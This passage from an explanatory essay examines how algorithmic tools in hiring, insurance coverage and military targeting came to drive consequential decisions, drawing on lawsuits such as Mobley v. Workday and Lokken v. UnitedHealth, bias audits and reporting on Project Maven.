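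The plaintiffs have had trouble getting evidence. Workday says it rigorously tests its products to confirm that they do not harm protected groups, but applicants cannot check whether the testing is sound. In May 2026, a magistrate judge ruled that attorney-client privilege protects the bias-testing data, partly because Workday's attorneys had curated it, according to *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing And Applicant Data* by Maatman, Brown and Underwood. In an earlier discovery ruling, *Mobley v. Workday, Inc* (2025), the US District Court for the Northern District of California accepted Workday's statement that it had no group-membership data for the evaluation data the plaintiffs asked about.

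In September 2026 the plaintiffs asked Lin to certify a class action. On November 10 Workday opposed that request and asked her to break up the age collective, which more than 15,000 people had joined. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) summarizes the company's filings. The filings concern three features: Candidate Skills Match; Spotlight, which measures how well an application fits a job; and Fetch, which brings past applicants to recruiters' attention. Workday says that customers turn on and configure these features, and that there is no evidence its AI scored the overwhelming majority of the people who joined the collective. The plaintiffs' declarations describe rejection or silence from 112 employers that had enabled one of the features and from nearly 500 that had not.

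If those figures are right, most of the employers in the declarations were not using the disputed features. The similar outcomes are weaker evidence, because when about 12 of every 13 applications fail, most applicants will be rejected or get no reply whether or not a tool is biased. A better test would compare how often older and younger applicants advance when a feature is on, but Workday says the data the plaintiffs obtained contain no ages. Lin is due to hear both motions on March 9, 2027, and has not yet ruled on whether the tools discriminate.

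### Eightfold and the applicant's right to see a score

Erin Kistler and Sruti Bhaumik sued another vendor, Eightfold AI, in a California state court in January 2026. They argue that Eightfold's applicant scores are consumer reports under the Fair Credit Reporting Act of 1970, just as credit reports and background checks are. This argument does not require them to prove discrimination.

The Fair Credit Reporting Act defines a consumer report as information about a person's character, reputation or personal characteristics, among other things, that a consumer reporting agency supplies for use in deciding on credit, insurance or employment. An employer must tell an applicant and get written permission before obtaining such a report, and must provide a copy before rejecting the applicant because of it. The applicant can dispute errors. Because the definition depends partly on how the information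 is used, calling a score a description would not exempt it.

The plaintiffs allege that Eightfold collected personal information from unverified third-party sources and used it to rank candidates by "likelihood of success", according to HR Dive. Eightfold replied that its platform uses data candidates choose to share or its customers provide, and that it does not scrape social media. The dispute matters because a company must assemble or evaluate information for others to count as a consumer reporting agency. A vendor that only processes the applications an employer receives can more plausibly call itself the employer's tool.

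The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau took a view close to the plaintiffs' in an October 2024 circular, but withdrew the circular in May 2025. *AI Hiring Lawsuits Shaping Employment Law* (Mills, October 2026) still described the suit as testing whether AI scores trigger duties under the Act.

### Personality from a video or a résumé

Other vendors have tried to infer what applicants are like as well as what they can do. HireVue started in 2004 by recording interviews for employers to watch later. It later sold software that scored the recordings based on applicants' words, tone of voice and facial movements. In 2019 the Electronic Privacy Information Center, an American advocacy group, complained to the Federal Trade Commission that the practice was unfair and deceptive.

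HireVue announced in January 2021 that it had stopped analyzing faces. It said language analysis had improved so much that visual data no longer added much predictive power. Kevin Parker, then its chief executive, told Wired that public concern had also played a part. After dropping this doubtful input, HireVue continued to score what applicants said and to make recommendations from those scores.

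Scoring speech depends on transcribing it correctly. In March 2025 the ACLU filed a complaint on behalf of a deaf Indigenous woman whom Intuit, a software company, had turned down for promotion after a HireVue interview. The ACLU argued that automated speech recognition works worse for deaf speakers. HireVue replied that Intuit had not used HireVue's AI scoring in that interview, so the two sides disagreed, as in the Workday case, about whether software had scored the applicant.

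Humantic AI and Crystal claim to infer personality from a résumé or a social media profile. Both report DiSC scores, which describe people by dominance, influence, steadiness and conscientiousness. In *An external stability audit framework to test the validity of personality prediction in AI hiring* (2022), Alene Rhea, Kelsey Markey, Lauren D'Arinzo and colleagues tested whether the scores stayed the same when only irrelevant details changed. They submitted materials from fewer than 100 graduate students, changing one detail at a time, such as the file format, the submission date, or whether the résumé included a LinkedIn address. They also compared scores from the same person's résumé and online profiles.

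Crystal often gave different scores to the same résumé as a PDF and as plain text. Humantic AI linked applicants to other data, often incorrectly, and a LinkedIn address could affect the result. Rhea and colleagues concluded that neither system was a valid testing instrument. They did not need to know anyone's true personality, because conflicting scores for the same person cannot all be correct.

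A common standard in psychological testing is a reliability of at least 0.90 for important decisions about individuals. Even when two scorings of the same applicants correlate at 0.90, about three in ten of those in the top tenth the first time will drop out of it the second time, assuming scores follow a bell curve. At a correlation of 0.50, about two-thirds will. An unstable score might do little harm if it only prompts discussion, but an employer that used it to interview only the top tenth would be choosing partly at random.

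### Asking a language model to summarize or to choose

Newer audits have found similar instability in language models. *Who Does the Giant Number Pile Like Best* (Preethi Seshadri and Seraphina Goldfarb-Tarrant, 2025) compared summarizing with ranking, using synthetic résumés altered to signal different races and genders. Summaries differed by race in about 10 percent of cases and by gender in about 1 percent. When ranking, every model selected unevenly across groups. The rankings were about as sensitive to changes unrelated to demographics, which suggests general fragility as well as bias. The two tasks used different kinds of model and different measures, so the switch to ranking does not fully explain the gap in results.

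David Rozado's *Gender and Positional Biases in LLM-Based Hiring Decisions* (2025) tested 22 models on pairs of matched résumés, one with a man's name and one with a woman's, and swapped the names between trials. When asked to choose between the two, the models consistently favored women and also tended to favor whichever candidate came first. When they rated résumés one at a time, the gender difference was negligible. These results are compatible, because a model that rates one applicant 8.1 and another 8.0 can still choose the higher-rated one every time.

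The direction of bias varies too. In *Gender, Race, and Intersectional Bias in Resume Screening via Language Model Retrieval* (2024), Kyra Wilson and Aylin Caliskan tested models that match résumés to job descriptions by similarity. The models favored names associated with white people in 85 percent of comparisons and women's names in only 11 percent. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (2025), Adam Karvonen and Samuel Marks found that chat models favored Black and female candidates once the prompts included realistic details about the employer. So an employer cannot assume that one model's test results apply to another, or even to the same model with a longer prompt. Developers have since replaced many of the models in these experiments.

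Applicants now use language models too. *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring* (Jiannan Xu, Gujie Li and Jane Yi Jiang, 2025) simulated hiring for 24 occupations. An applicant whose résumé was written by the same model that judged it was 23 to 60 percent more likely to be shortlisted than an equally qualified applicant who wrote their own.

### The employers' case

Employers need some way to handle the volume of applications, and people screening without software are not neutral. For *Systemic Discrimination Among Large U.S. Employers* (2022), Patrick Kline, Evan Rose and Christopher Walters sent about 83,000 fictitious applications to 108 of the largest American companies. Distinctively Black names reduced the chance of a reply by 2.1 percentage points. Human screeners also get tired and apply different standards from one day to the next. Software can at least apply the same rule to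 everyone, and an auditor can rerun it.

Recommendations can also improve hiring. *Discretion in Hiring* (Mitchell Hoffman, Lisa Kahn and Danielle Li, 2018) studied 15 companies that introduced a job test for low-skilled service workers. New hires stayed about 15 percent longer, and managers who overrode the test's recommendations more often had hires who left sooner. This is a serious objection to the idea that human judgment always makes a tool safer. But the vendor had built the test for selection, and the researchers checked it against how long people stayed, so the result is not evidence for a skills match or personality score that nobody has checked in that way.

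AI can help with hiring without ranking applicants. In *Voice AI in Firms*, Brian Jabarian and Luca Henkel (2025) randomly assigned 70,000 applicants for customer service jobs to an interview with a human recruiter or an AI voice agent. Human recruiters made the hiring decisions in both groups. The AI interviews led to 12 percent more job offers, and more of the new hires were still in their jobs a month later.

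### Products sold for selection from the start

Eightfold and HiredScore fail the first test for function creep because their vendors sold them from the start to rank applicants and help employers choose among them. People can object that such tools are inaccurate, secret or discriminatory, but those problems are separate from function creep. HireVue moved from recording interviews to scoring them, but it openly sold the scoring as a new product and said it validated its models. That makes it a weak case of function creep, even if the facial analysis was a bad idea.

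Workday is harder to classify. Its platform has grown from handling applications to scoring them, but the company advertised the new features, and the privilege ruling keeps outsiders from assessing its tests. Creep is easier to imagine at an individual employer. A company might turn on Candidate Skills Match to help recruiters find strong applicants sooner, and a year later its recruiters might no longer open applications labeled "low". Proving this would require the employer's original instructions and a record of which applications recruiters opened.

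Crystal, the clearest case, launched in 2015 to advise people on how to write emails to someone with a given personality, and later offered its profiles for hiring. Wiley, which publishes a leading DiSC questionnaire, does not recommend using it to screen applicants. That advice does not bind Crystal, which is a separate product, but both use DiSC, which people mainly apply to communication and teamwork. On the third test, the audit by Rhea and colleagues makes it hard to believe that anyone had adequately checked whether the scores were stable before recruiters began to use them.

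The closest thing a general-purpose language model has to an original purpose is the use an employer wrote down when adopting it. If the employer approved the model for summarizing long applications, a recruiter can change that use with a one-sentence request to name the five best applicants.

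## How did insurers' prediction and imaging tools come to shape coverage decisions?

Insurers buy forecasts of how long a patient will need nursing care, what a member will cost next year, or whether a roof will withstand hail. These forecasts don't determine whether to pay a claim or keep a customer, but an insurer can refuse to renew every home policy with a roof score below a cutoff, or treat a patient's expected discharge date as the day to stop paying. UnitedHealth, the largest American health insurer, denies using a tool called nH Predict in this second way, and a lawsuit over that question has been under way since 2023.

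### From a length of stay to a last day of payment

Medicare is the federal health insurance program for people aged 65 and over and some younger people with disabilities. Medicare Advantage plans are private alternatives. The government pays each plan a largely fixed amount per member, so a plan keeps more of that money when its members use less care. After a hospital stay, many older patients move to a skilled nursing facility for daily nursing or rehabilitation. Traditional Medicare covers up to 100 days there for patients who qualify. Private plans review ongoing stays and can stop paying much sooner.

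naviHealth manages these stays for several insurers, and UnitedHealth bought the company in 2020. Casey Ross and Bob Herman of the health news site STAT described its tool in a 2023 series, which appears on The Pulitzer Prizes' *Finalist* page. nH Predict takes details such as a patient's diagnosis, age, living situation and physical function, and looks for similar people in a database of six million past patients. It then produces a six-page report with an estimated length of stay and a target discharge date. Even an accurate estimate of when similar patients went home is not a judgment that this patient is ready to go. If the estimate falls in the middle of the range, about half of such patients will stay longer.

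In 2019, a prediction tool estimated that Frances Walter, an 85-year-old Wisconsin woman with a shattered shoulder, would need 16.6 days of care. Her insurer, Security Health Plan, stopped paying on the 17th day. Medical notes show that she was in severe pain and could not dress herself or use the bathroom without help. Two days before the denial, a naviHealth medical director had cited the estimate when asserting that she no longer met Medicare's criteria. More than a year later, a federal judge called the insurer's conclusion "at best, speculative" and found that it owed Walter for more than three weeks of care.

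In 2020 the tool predicted a 15-day stay for Dolores Millam, a UnitedHealthcare member whose doctor had told her to keep weight off a broken leg for at least six weeks. The notice that payment had ended came a couple of days after the predicted date. She stayed for nearly three months, and a judge later ordered the insurer to cover her bill of almost $40,000. Ross and Herman chose these cases because they went badly, so the cases don't show how often payment stopped on the predicted day.

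According to UnitedHealth Group's *Defendants' Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs' Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026), care coordinators, usually nurses or therapists, use nH Predict to plan for discharge, for example by arranging home care or ordering safety equipment. The company says coordinators can approve more days but cannot deny them. If a coordinator can't determine that continued care is necessary, the case goes to one of about 122 physician medical directors. The company says these physicians apply Medicare's criteria to each patient without relying on the tool.

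The same filing acknowledges that coordinators also use nH Predict to help schedule those reviews, though they have the final say over the dates. The estimate can therefore affect coverage even if every physician ignores it. A patient who loses coverage at a review on day 16 would probably have had nine more days of paid care if the review had been on day 25.

Coordinators also had a reason to keep to the estimate. In *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn't New. Here's Where It Actually Stands*, Wendell Potter (2026), a former insurance executive who now criticizes the industry, recounts STAT's finding that naviHealth set a 2023 target of keeping rehabilitation stays within 1 percent of the projected days, and that staff who missed it risked discipline. STAT also reported that the target had been 3 percent a year earlier.

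For a single patient, 1 percent of 16.6 days is about four hours, so the target presumably applied to an average. Suppose a coordinator has 20 patients with projected stays of 15 days each, 300 days in all. A 3 percent margin allows nine extra days across the group, and a 1 percent margin allows three. Under the 1 percent margin, one patient who needs another week would put the coordinator over the limit unless other patients left early.

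### Estate of Lokken v. UnitedHealth

Gene Lokken, a 91-year-old Wisconsin man, fractured his leg and ankle in 2022. According to Potter, UnitedHealthcare covered about 19 days of rehabilitation, and his family then paid for nearly a year of care until he died. His estate and other UnitedHealthcare members or their families sued in November 2023, alleging that UnitedHealth had used the nH Predict tool in place of physicians to decide coverage. The Hospitalist reports that naviHealth said the suit had no merit and that it did not use the tool for coverage determinations.

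The case became widely known for the complaint's claim that the tool has a "90% error rate", which refers to the share of appealed denials that were reversed. The complaint also alleges that only about 0.2 percent of policyholders appeal. If 2 of every 1,000 denied patients appeal, then even if both succeed, we can't tell how many of the other 998 denials were wrong. Patients with strong cases may be more likely to appeal, in which case the true share of wrong denials is lower than 90 percent. UnitedHealth denies the allegation, and its lawyers add in UnitedHealth Group's *Second Amended Answer to First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2026) that some of the data appears to cover the whole Medicare Advantage market. Potter's 2023 figures for that market are less extreme but still troubling. Patients appealed about 12 percent of denied requests for advance approval, and more than 80 percent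 of those appeals succeeded.

In February 2025, Judge John Tunheim of the US District Court for the District of Minnesota narrowed the suit in his *Memorandum Opinion and Order* (2025). He first addressed the issue that no plaintiff had finished Medicare's appeals process, which people normally must do before suing. The plaintiffs alleged that UnitedHealth issued new denials after successful appeals and paid the few claims that got close to a final decision. Taking those allegations as true, Tunheim found that finishing the process would be futile and excused the plaintiffs from it.

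He then dismissed five of the seven claims, including insurance bad faith and unfair competition, because federal Medicare law overrides most state law on these plans. Two contract claims survived because UnitedHealth had promised members in its documents that "Clinical Services Staff and Physicians make decisions" about their care, and a court can check whether the company kept that promise without deciding what Medicare should cover. The case may therefore establish who or what made the decisions, but is unlikely to show whether nH Predict's estimates were accurate.

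In March 2026, Magistrate Judge Shannon Elkins granted the plaintiffs much of what they wanted, ordering UnitedHealth to hand over documents on the tool's development goals, including whether its makers designed it to replace physicians' decisions. Her ruling, the US District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (2026), also covers projected savings, reviews by the company's AI Review Board, and care coordinators' pay and performance evaluations, but excludes the tool's source code and underlying data. The company had until April 29 to comply, according to InsuranceNewsNet's *Judge gives UnitedHealth until April 29 to hand over AI claim denial* report.

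In Estate of Gene B. Lokken's *Plaintiffs' Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants' Motion* (2026), the plaintiffs also argue that members overpaid because they did not get the clinician review their premiums paid for. UnitedHealth wants to respond with the filed-rate doctrine, under which courts generally do not second-guess prices a company has filed with a regulator. Elkins allowed that defense on September 1, over the plaintiffs' objection that it came too late.

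UnitedHealth noted in its September answer that the court has not certified a class. In May, *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (Elkins, 2026) had set December 31, 2026 as the deadline for requesting certification and about December 6, 2027 as the trial-ready date, but in September Elkins told both sides to propose extensions. Humana, which also used naviHealth, faces a similar suit in Kentucky. *Memorandum Opinion & Order* (US District Court, Louisville Division, 2025) dismissed some claims in that suit and let others proceed.

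### The Senate's denial figures

In October 2024, the majority staff of the US Senate's Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations published *Refusal of Recovery*, a report on the three largest Medicare Advantage insurers. UnitedHealthcare denied 10.9 percent of requests for advance approval of post-acute care in 2020 and 22.7 percent in 2022. Its denial rate for skilled nursing facilities was nine times higher in 2022 than in 2019. naviHealth had begun managing such care for UnitedHealthcare in July 2019. Elkins cited the increase in denials when she ordered the company to produce older documents.

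These figures can't isolate the effect of nH Predict, although the timing is suspicious. They count refusals to let a stay begin, while the main complaint about the tool is that it cut stays short. The overall rate also includes rehabilitation hospitals and long-term acute care hospitals, where UnitedHealth says it does not use the tool. When naviHealth took over the reviews, it brought its own staff, training and procedures along with its software, and any of these could have raised denials. 2020 is also an awkward baseline because UnitedHealthcare suspended advance approval for post-acute care for part of that spring, as hospitals filled with COVID-19 patients.

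UnitedHealth's defense also has a gap. Its lawyers write that medical directors never relied on nH Predict to deny care at the approval stage, and that coordinators have not used it for any part of those reviews "since May 2023". That wording suggests that coordinators did use it at that stage during the years the Senate studied. Comparing the dates UnitedHealth stopped paying for individual stays with the dates the tool predicted would provide better evidence. If payment ended on the predicted day much more often than patients' medical records could explain, the estimate was probably acting as a deadline.

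### What Medicare allows

Federal officials proposed tighter rules for Medicare Advantage in December 2022 and adopted them in April 2023, for coverage beginning in 2024. Plans must follow traditional Medicare's coverage criteria. They may write their own criteria only where Medicare's are not fully established, and they must publish those criteria and base them on accepted treatment guidelines or clinical literature. A plan must judge medical necessity from the individual's circumstances, including medical history and physicians' recommendations. Before a plan issues a denial based on medical necessity, a physician or other qualified professional must review it.

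In February 2024 the Centers for Medicare and Medicaid Services explained how its 2023 rules apply to algorithms. A plan may use software to help predict how long a patient will stay, but it may not end post-acute care based on that prediction alone and must first reassess the patient's condition. The rule closely fits Walter's case, but it came too late for her or Lokken. In April 2025 the agency declined to finalize a proposal on AI and equitable access to care, but left the 2023 rules in place.

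The guidance rules out the simplest abuse, in which software picks the date when the plan stops paying. It is harder to apply when a prediction sets the date of the review and a physician then signs the denial. An auditor who looked only at the denial would see an individual assessment and a doctor's name, but not the coordinator's performance target, which would be in a different file.

### A new function or stricter enforcement?

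nH Predict may have changed function, or UnitedHealth may have enforced an old function more strictly. If naviHealth first used the estimates to plan discharges and later used them to decide when to stop paying, the tool changed function. If the estimates were always supposed to limit stays, and the company merely reduced the permitted margin from 3 percent to 1 percent, then it enforced them more strictly. A patient could lose the same week of care either way, but an investigator would need different evidence: old manuals and contracts for a change of function, and successive performance targets for stricter enforcement.

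The evidence is mixed on the first of the three tests for function creep, a documented original purpose. UnitedHealth describes the tool as a planning aid. But Tom Scully, the former Medicare chief who founded naviHealth, bought the small firm that had developed the algorithm because he saw a business in reducing long nursing home stays. naviHealth offered insurers a share of the savings. Scully told STAT that the tool had value and that he did not believe it restricted necessary care in his time. Shorter stays therefore seem to have been part of the purpose from the start, though this doesn't show that anyone intended the estimate to override a patient's condition.

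The second test, a consequential later use, is easier to meet. A naviHealth medical director cited the estimate in Walter's case, although the case involved another insurer and predated UnitedHealth's ownership of naviHealth. On the third, when STAT investigated, naviHealth had not published any study of the tool's real-world performance or shared its internal tests. Overall, stricter enforcement is better documented than a change of function. The development documents that Elkins ordered UnitedHealth to produce could change that.

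### When predicted cost stood in for medical need

The hospital risk score that Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues audited, made by another UnitedHealth subsidiary, Optum, shows how a tool can go wrong even when its use doesn't change. Hospitals and insurers used such scores to find patients for care management programs, which give people with complex illnesses extra help such as dedicated nurses and additional appointments. The score predicted how much a patient's care would cost the next year.

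In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (2019), Obermeyer and colleagues examined scores and medical records for 6,079 Black and 43,539 white primary care patients at a large academic hospital. Patients in the top 3 percent of scores automatically qualified for consideration, while other patients above the 55th percentile were referred to their doctors for review. When the researchers compared patients with equal scores, they found that Black patients at the automatic cutoff had about 26 percent more chronic illnesses than white patients.

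The algorithm did not use race as an input, and it predicted costs about equally well for Black and white patients. But care for Black patients cost about $1,800 a year less than care for white patients with the same number of chronic illnesses, partly because Black patients had less access to care. A Black patient therefore generally had to be sicker than a white patient to qualify for the same help.

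To measure the effect on selection, Obermeyer and colleagues simulated replacing the healthiest white patients above the cutoff with sicker Black patients below it, until no further swap would have brought in someone sicker. Of the patients automatically selected, the share who were Black rose from 17.7 percent to 46.5 percent. Black patients made up only about 12 percent of the sample, so a head count would have suggested that the program already favored them, and the bias appeared only when the researchers compared patients by how sick they were.

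The researchers contacted the manufacturer, which repeated the analysis on about 3.7 million patients and found the same problem. Together they tried predicting a mix of health and cost instead of cost alone, which reduced the excess illness among Black patients by 84 percent. In October 2019, New York regulators wrote to UnitedHealth, asking it to show that the algorithm did not discriminate or to stop using it. Optum replied that cost was one of several elements and that doctors should add their own knowledge of the patient. In 2024 the federal health department adopted a rule requiring health providers and insurers that receive its funds to make reasonable efforts to find and reduce discrimination from such tools.

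The score does not meet the first test for function creep because Optum sold it for choosing patients from the start. The mistake was in the product's design. The use of cost prediction more broadly did change over time, since actuaries had developed it to set payments before anyone used it to decide who needed a nurse.

### Roofs seen from above

Roof imagery had a clearer purpose early on, when contractors and insurers used it to work out what a repair should cost or what an insurer owed. EagleView, founded in 2008, sold measurements of a roof's area and slope so that contractors and claims adjusters could price repairs without climbing ladders. During the 2017 hurricane season, an insurance industry program photographed storm-hit areas so that insurers could begin handling claims before adjusters could reach the houses.

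The same kind of image can help an insurer decide whether to keep a customer. Software matches a photograph to an address, outlines the building, and labels features such as missing shingles, stains, tarps and overhanging branches. It may combine these into a condition score. The insurer decides whether a low score leads to an inspection, a request for repairs or a nonrenewal notice, which tells the homeowner that coverage will end when the policy expires.

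Each step can introduce errors. The photograph may predate a new roof, or the software may assign it to the house next door. Stains and shadows can resemble damage. Resolution is also a limit. If each pixel is 7.5 centimeters wide, the visible part of a standard shingle tab is only about four pixels by two. An image that coarse can show a bare patch but not brittle shingles or rotting wood underneath.

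The Wall Street Journal's *Insurers Are Spying on Your Home From the Sky* (2024) reports that CSAA Insurance dropped Cindy Picos, a California homeowner, because of aerial photographs that she said it would not let her see. She paid for an independent inspection, which found that the roof had another ten years of life, but the company would not reconsider. The inspector could have been wrong, but Picos could not check whether the photographs showed her own roof. By then, the industry's imaging program, by its own account, covered areas where 99 percent of Americans live.

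Insurers have good reasons to check the condition of roofs. Severe thunderstorms cost American insurers more than $50 billion in 2023, and much of the loss from such storms comes from hail damage to roofs. Many companies used to inspect a house when they first insured it and seldom afterward. An aerial photograph costs far less than a visit, and the insurer can use it to warn the owner of a problem before the roof leaks. If an insurer can't tell which roofs are in good condition, owners who maintain their roofs end up subsidizing those who don't.

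State regulators have mostly responded with rules about notice and oversight. California requires at least 75 days' notice before an insurer lets a home policy lapse. The National Association of Insurance Commissioners, the state regulators' joint body, adopted a model bulletin on AI in December 2023, and about half the states had taken it up by 2025. Under the bulletin, insurers should keep a written program for governing AI, including systems they buy from vendors, and should expect regulators to ask for testing records. A Texas law passed in 2025 requires insurers to explain in writing why they decline, cancel or do not renew a policy. AB 75, a California bill introduced for the 2025 session, proposed giving homeowners notice of aerial photography and access to the images.

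The market for these scores has also consolidated. In January 2025 Moody's, which already owned a leading catastrophe-modeling business, announced that it was buying CAPE Analytics, whose software grades roofs from "excellent" to "severe". CAPE had marketed its product for underwriting (deciding whom to insure and at what price), so using its grades that way is not function creep. The images are a better example of it, because some were taken to measure repairs and settle claims, and insurers now use the same kind of photograph to drop customers. Whether that use was properly evaluated varies by company. A vendor can show that low-scoring roofs produce more claims on average, which helps in setting prices, but an insurer that drops individual homeowners also needs to know how often sound roofs fall below its cutoff.

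An insurer's internal rules would show whether it had changed the tool's function. Suppose it once sent an inspector to every roof graded "severe" and now sends those owners a nonrenewal notice instead. The software and the cutoff are the same, but the insurer now uses the grade to drop coverage rather than to choose which houses to inspect. If it had always sent notices for "severe" roofs and now sends them for "poor" ones too, it has lowered its tolerance for risk without changing the tool's function. More homeowners might lose coverage under the second change, but only the first removes an inspection that could have caught a mistake.

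## How did military image analysis grow into software that proposes strikes?

In April 2017, Deputy Defense Secretary Robert Work set up Project Maven, a Pentagon team that would apply machine learning to drone video. The project has since produced a platform on which an officer can select a target that software has detected, compare a ranked list of weapons that could hit it, and order the strike. This could be function creep or the original plan carried out, depending largely on how one reads the documents from 2017.

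### A memo about drone video

Work's memo, the Department of Defense's *Establishment of an Algorithmic Warfare Cross-Functional Team (Project Maven)* (2017), gave the team the narrow first task of speeding up or automating the processing of drone video for the campaign against the Islamic State. The software would detect objects, classify them and alert analysts. American drones over Iraq and Afghanistan recorded more video than the available analysts could watch, and some of it was never reviewed, according to *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from the Washington think tank CSIS.

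Work's aims were much broader than the first task. He expected the software to "enhance military decision-making", and once it worked on video, the team was to bring similar technology into "other defense intelligence mission areas". But he wrote nothing about recommending targets or choosing weapons, and he put the team under the Pentagon's intelligence chief rather than a combat command.

The Department of Defense's *Project Maven to Deploy Computer Algorithms to War Zone by Year’s End* reports a conference talk that year in which Drew Cukor, the Marine colonel who ran the team, described its plans. The software would start with 38 classes of object, and Cukor hoped that one analyst would eventually do two or three times as much work. He predicted, but did not promise, that AI would not be selecting targets in combat "any time soon". In the same talk he said that people and computers together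 would make weapon systems better at detecting objects, so he was already thinking about weapons.

### Google leaves and Palantir builds a platform

The program's budget is classified, and its records have for years been exempt from release under the Freedom of Information Act. The fullest public account is therefore journalist Katrina Manson's book *Project Maven*, which draws on hundreds of interviews. Kraus (2026) reviews the book and retells much of the history in *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare*.

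The Maven team got its first algorithms to Somalia by the end of 2017, but the special operators there found them useless and disconnected the software. With a contractor's help, they later found it useful at times. During one live raid, an algorithm detected a person hiding in the bushes whom every human screener had missed. More than half of Maven's early detections were wrong, though.

In 2018, Google employees discovered that their company was working on Maven and protested. Google decided not to renew its contract and promised not to use its AI for weapons or surveillance, a promise it dropped less than seven years later. The military kept using Google's algorithms for more than a year after the protest. They supported operations in Afghanistan until the contract ended in 2019, and another company then maintained them until Apple bought that company in early 2020 and stopped the work.

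At first, most users saw Maven's detections in the programs they already used to watch drone video. In 2018 Cukor began working with several organizations, including Palantir, on a single platform to display the detections with video and other data. Palantir's prototype largely won out and became the Maven Smart System. The clearest date for Maven's move from analyzing images to helping choose targets is 2020, when the Army's 18th Airborne Corps began testing how the platform could directly assist with targeting.

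Russia's invasion of Ukraine in 2022 gave the corps a reason to use Maven this way every day. By May the corps was frequently sending the Ukrainians "points of interest", each typically with a slightly imprecise location, an elevation and a time. It sent 70 on some days and 267 on its busiest. The term was a euphemism that helped the United States avoid appearing to join the war. It is literally only descriptive, but Ukrainian crews with GPS-guided rockets could treat each point as a target.

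### From a drone feed to an order

"Maven" now refers to the whole program, including the computer-vision models that detect objects. The Maven Smart System is the platform that displays their output alongside many other kinds of data. The table shows how a possible target moves through the platform. It is based mainly on CSIS's description of the Pentagon's public demonstrations.

| Step | What the software does | What a person does |
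|---|---|---|
| Data feeds | Puts drone video, radar, intercepted signals and other sources on one map | Chooses an area or feed to examine |
| Detection | Draws a yellow box around a possible target and labels it | Looks at the box |
| Validation | Presents the label for review | Accepts or rejects it |
| Target record | Keeps the details together for the steps that follow | Decides whether to pursue the target |
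| Strike options | Ranks available weapons by factors such as time to strike, distance and fuel | Picks one |
| Order | Passes on the order | Orders the strike |
| Damage review | Shows new images of the site | Judges whether the strike worked |

US Central Command, which covers the Middle East, fed 179 data sources into its version of the software in 2024. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, said in March 2026 that the same work used to take eight or nine systems, with people "literally moving detections left and right". Moving detections by hand was slow, but each transfer may have given someone a chance to question the detection.

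Suppose a drone films a truck outside a village. The software labels it a vehicle, an analyst agrees, and an officer asks for strike options. The platform might rank a drone four minutes away above a jet that is closer but low on fuel. This ranking helps the officer decide how to hit the truck, but it does not help determine whether the people inside are fighters or farm workers. CSIS therefore documents a narrower kind of recommendation than the phrase "AI targeting" suggests.

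But the truck reaches that stage only because somebody accepted its label. One officer told Manson about agreeing with the algorithm in quick succession: "Accept. Accept. Accept." When review is that fast, a detection is close to a proposal, even though the screen still presents it as a label. General Chris Donahue, who commanded the 18th Airborne Corps when it began supporting Ukraine, agreed with Manson that Maven was a weapons system and said that "ultimately all this stuff will become automated".

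### Language models and target options

A computer-vision model can only apply the labels its developers trained it to use. The Maven Smart System also includes large language models, which can write plans. Sean Batir, a former Maven technology chief, told Manson that these models can find patterns across thousands of detections, help analysts interpret an enemy's intentions and help develop possible courses of action.

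In 2023, Palantir demonstrated an AI assistant in an invented battlefield scenario. An analyst asked it about conditions there, received several proposed courses of action and advanced parts of a plan from the same screen. The demonstration showed what the company hoped to build, not what soldiers were using. In March 2026, Palantir described a more concrete example, in which an AI agent took in detections from drone sensors and recommended possible next steps.

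An anonymous official at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which produces Maven's computer-vision models, told Manson that language models make targeting five times faster, on top of a tenfold gain from computer vision. If the two gains multiply, targeting is 50 times faster, but this is one official's estimate, and it doesn't measure how often the targets are right.

In June 2026, *Agentic-AI tool aims to give US commanders new target options 'within seconds'* (Tucker, 2026) described another tool, built from software agents that carry out tasks with some independence. This tool is meant to propose what to attack, which is a larger step than ranking the aircraft that could attack a target. Tucker also reported continuing concern about how the military will govern such agents.

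Defense One's *Maven is becoming the Pentagon’s everything app* reports that the Pentagon is also finding uses for the platform beyond targeting, in logistics, force readiness, supply chains and budgeting. These are better examples of growth than of function creep, because Stanley announced them at a public conference and most carry less immediate danger than a strike.

### The war with Iran

The war with Iran in 2026, which the Pentagon calls Operation Epic Fury, brought Maven many more users. The platform had about 50,000 users in January and more than 100,000 by September, according to *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026). Stanley said that Maven had helped the military strike 13,000 targets in 38 days, an average of about 340 a day.

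Accounts of the first day differ on what the software did. CSIS writes that the United States used the platform to "help strike" more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours. Kane and Chaudhry (2026), in *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System*, write that Central Command used Claude, a language model made by the American company Anthropic, through Maven to "generate and prioritize" roughly 1,000 targets. In the CSIS account, planners could have chosen every target in advance, since militaries keep lists of radars, airfields and other fixed sites long before a war, and the software might only have matched weapons to those sites. In Kane and Chaudhry's account, it also helped decide which targets to list and which to hit first.

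Public evidence does not settle which version is closer to the truth, and both could be true of different targets. The speed comparisons do not settle it either, because either kind of help could make a campaign faster. They also use different baselines. CSIS calls the first day's total a tenfold increase over what was possible before the platform, while Kane and Chaudhry say the tempo was more than double that of the opening phase of the 2003 invasion of Iraq.

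### Faster targeting and civilian deaths

The best-known evidence of Maven's usefulness comes from exercises that the 18th Airborne Corps held in 2023 and 2024. An assessment quoted by CSIS found that a targeting cell of roughly 20 people using the platform could match the performance of the cell of more than 2,000 that handled urgent targets in the Iraq war. Even allowing for other improvements in technology since 2003, that is an impressive reduction in staff, far beyond Cukor's hope of doubling or tripling an analyst's output. But mistaken targets in an exercise do not kill anyone, and the finding does not establish how many of the targets were correct.

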